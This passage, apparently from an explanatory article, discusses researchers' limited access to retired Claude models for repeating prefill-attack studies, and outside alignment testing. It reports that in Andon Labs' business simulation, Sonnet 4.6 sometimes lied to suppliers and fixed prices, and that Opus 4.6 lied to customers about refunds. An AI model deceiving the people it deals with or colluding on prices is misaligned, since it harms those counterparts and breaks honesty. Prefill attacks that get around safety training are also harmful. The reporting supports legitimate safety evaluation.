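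Anthropic's retirement notices offer continued access to only some models, which limits the studies researchers can repeat. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported successful prefill attacks on six Claude models in 2024, and of these only Claude 3 Opus is still offered. The notices also offer access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the two Claude models that Li and colleagues attacked, and Claude Sonnet 4, the model tested in *Any-Depth Alignment*.

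Researchers can't tell from old models whether the newest ones have the same weakness. They would need prefill on a current model, but Anthropic's programme covers only retired models, according to its notices. The company's verification programmes for Claude Mythos 5.2 don't restore prefill either.

Anthropic also arranges outside tests of some new models. The UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, examined Opus 4.6. Anthropic couldn't arrange a detailed outside assessment of Sonnet 4.6's alignment, partly because it or the potential assessors prioritized more capable models. Andon Labs did run its business simulation on Sonnet 4.6 and found the model about as aggressive as Opus 4.6. Sonnet sometimes lied to suppliers and fixed prices but, unlike Opus, didn't lie to customers about refunds.
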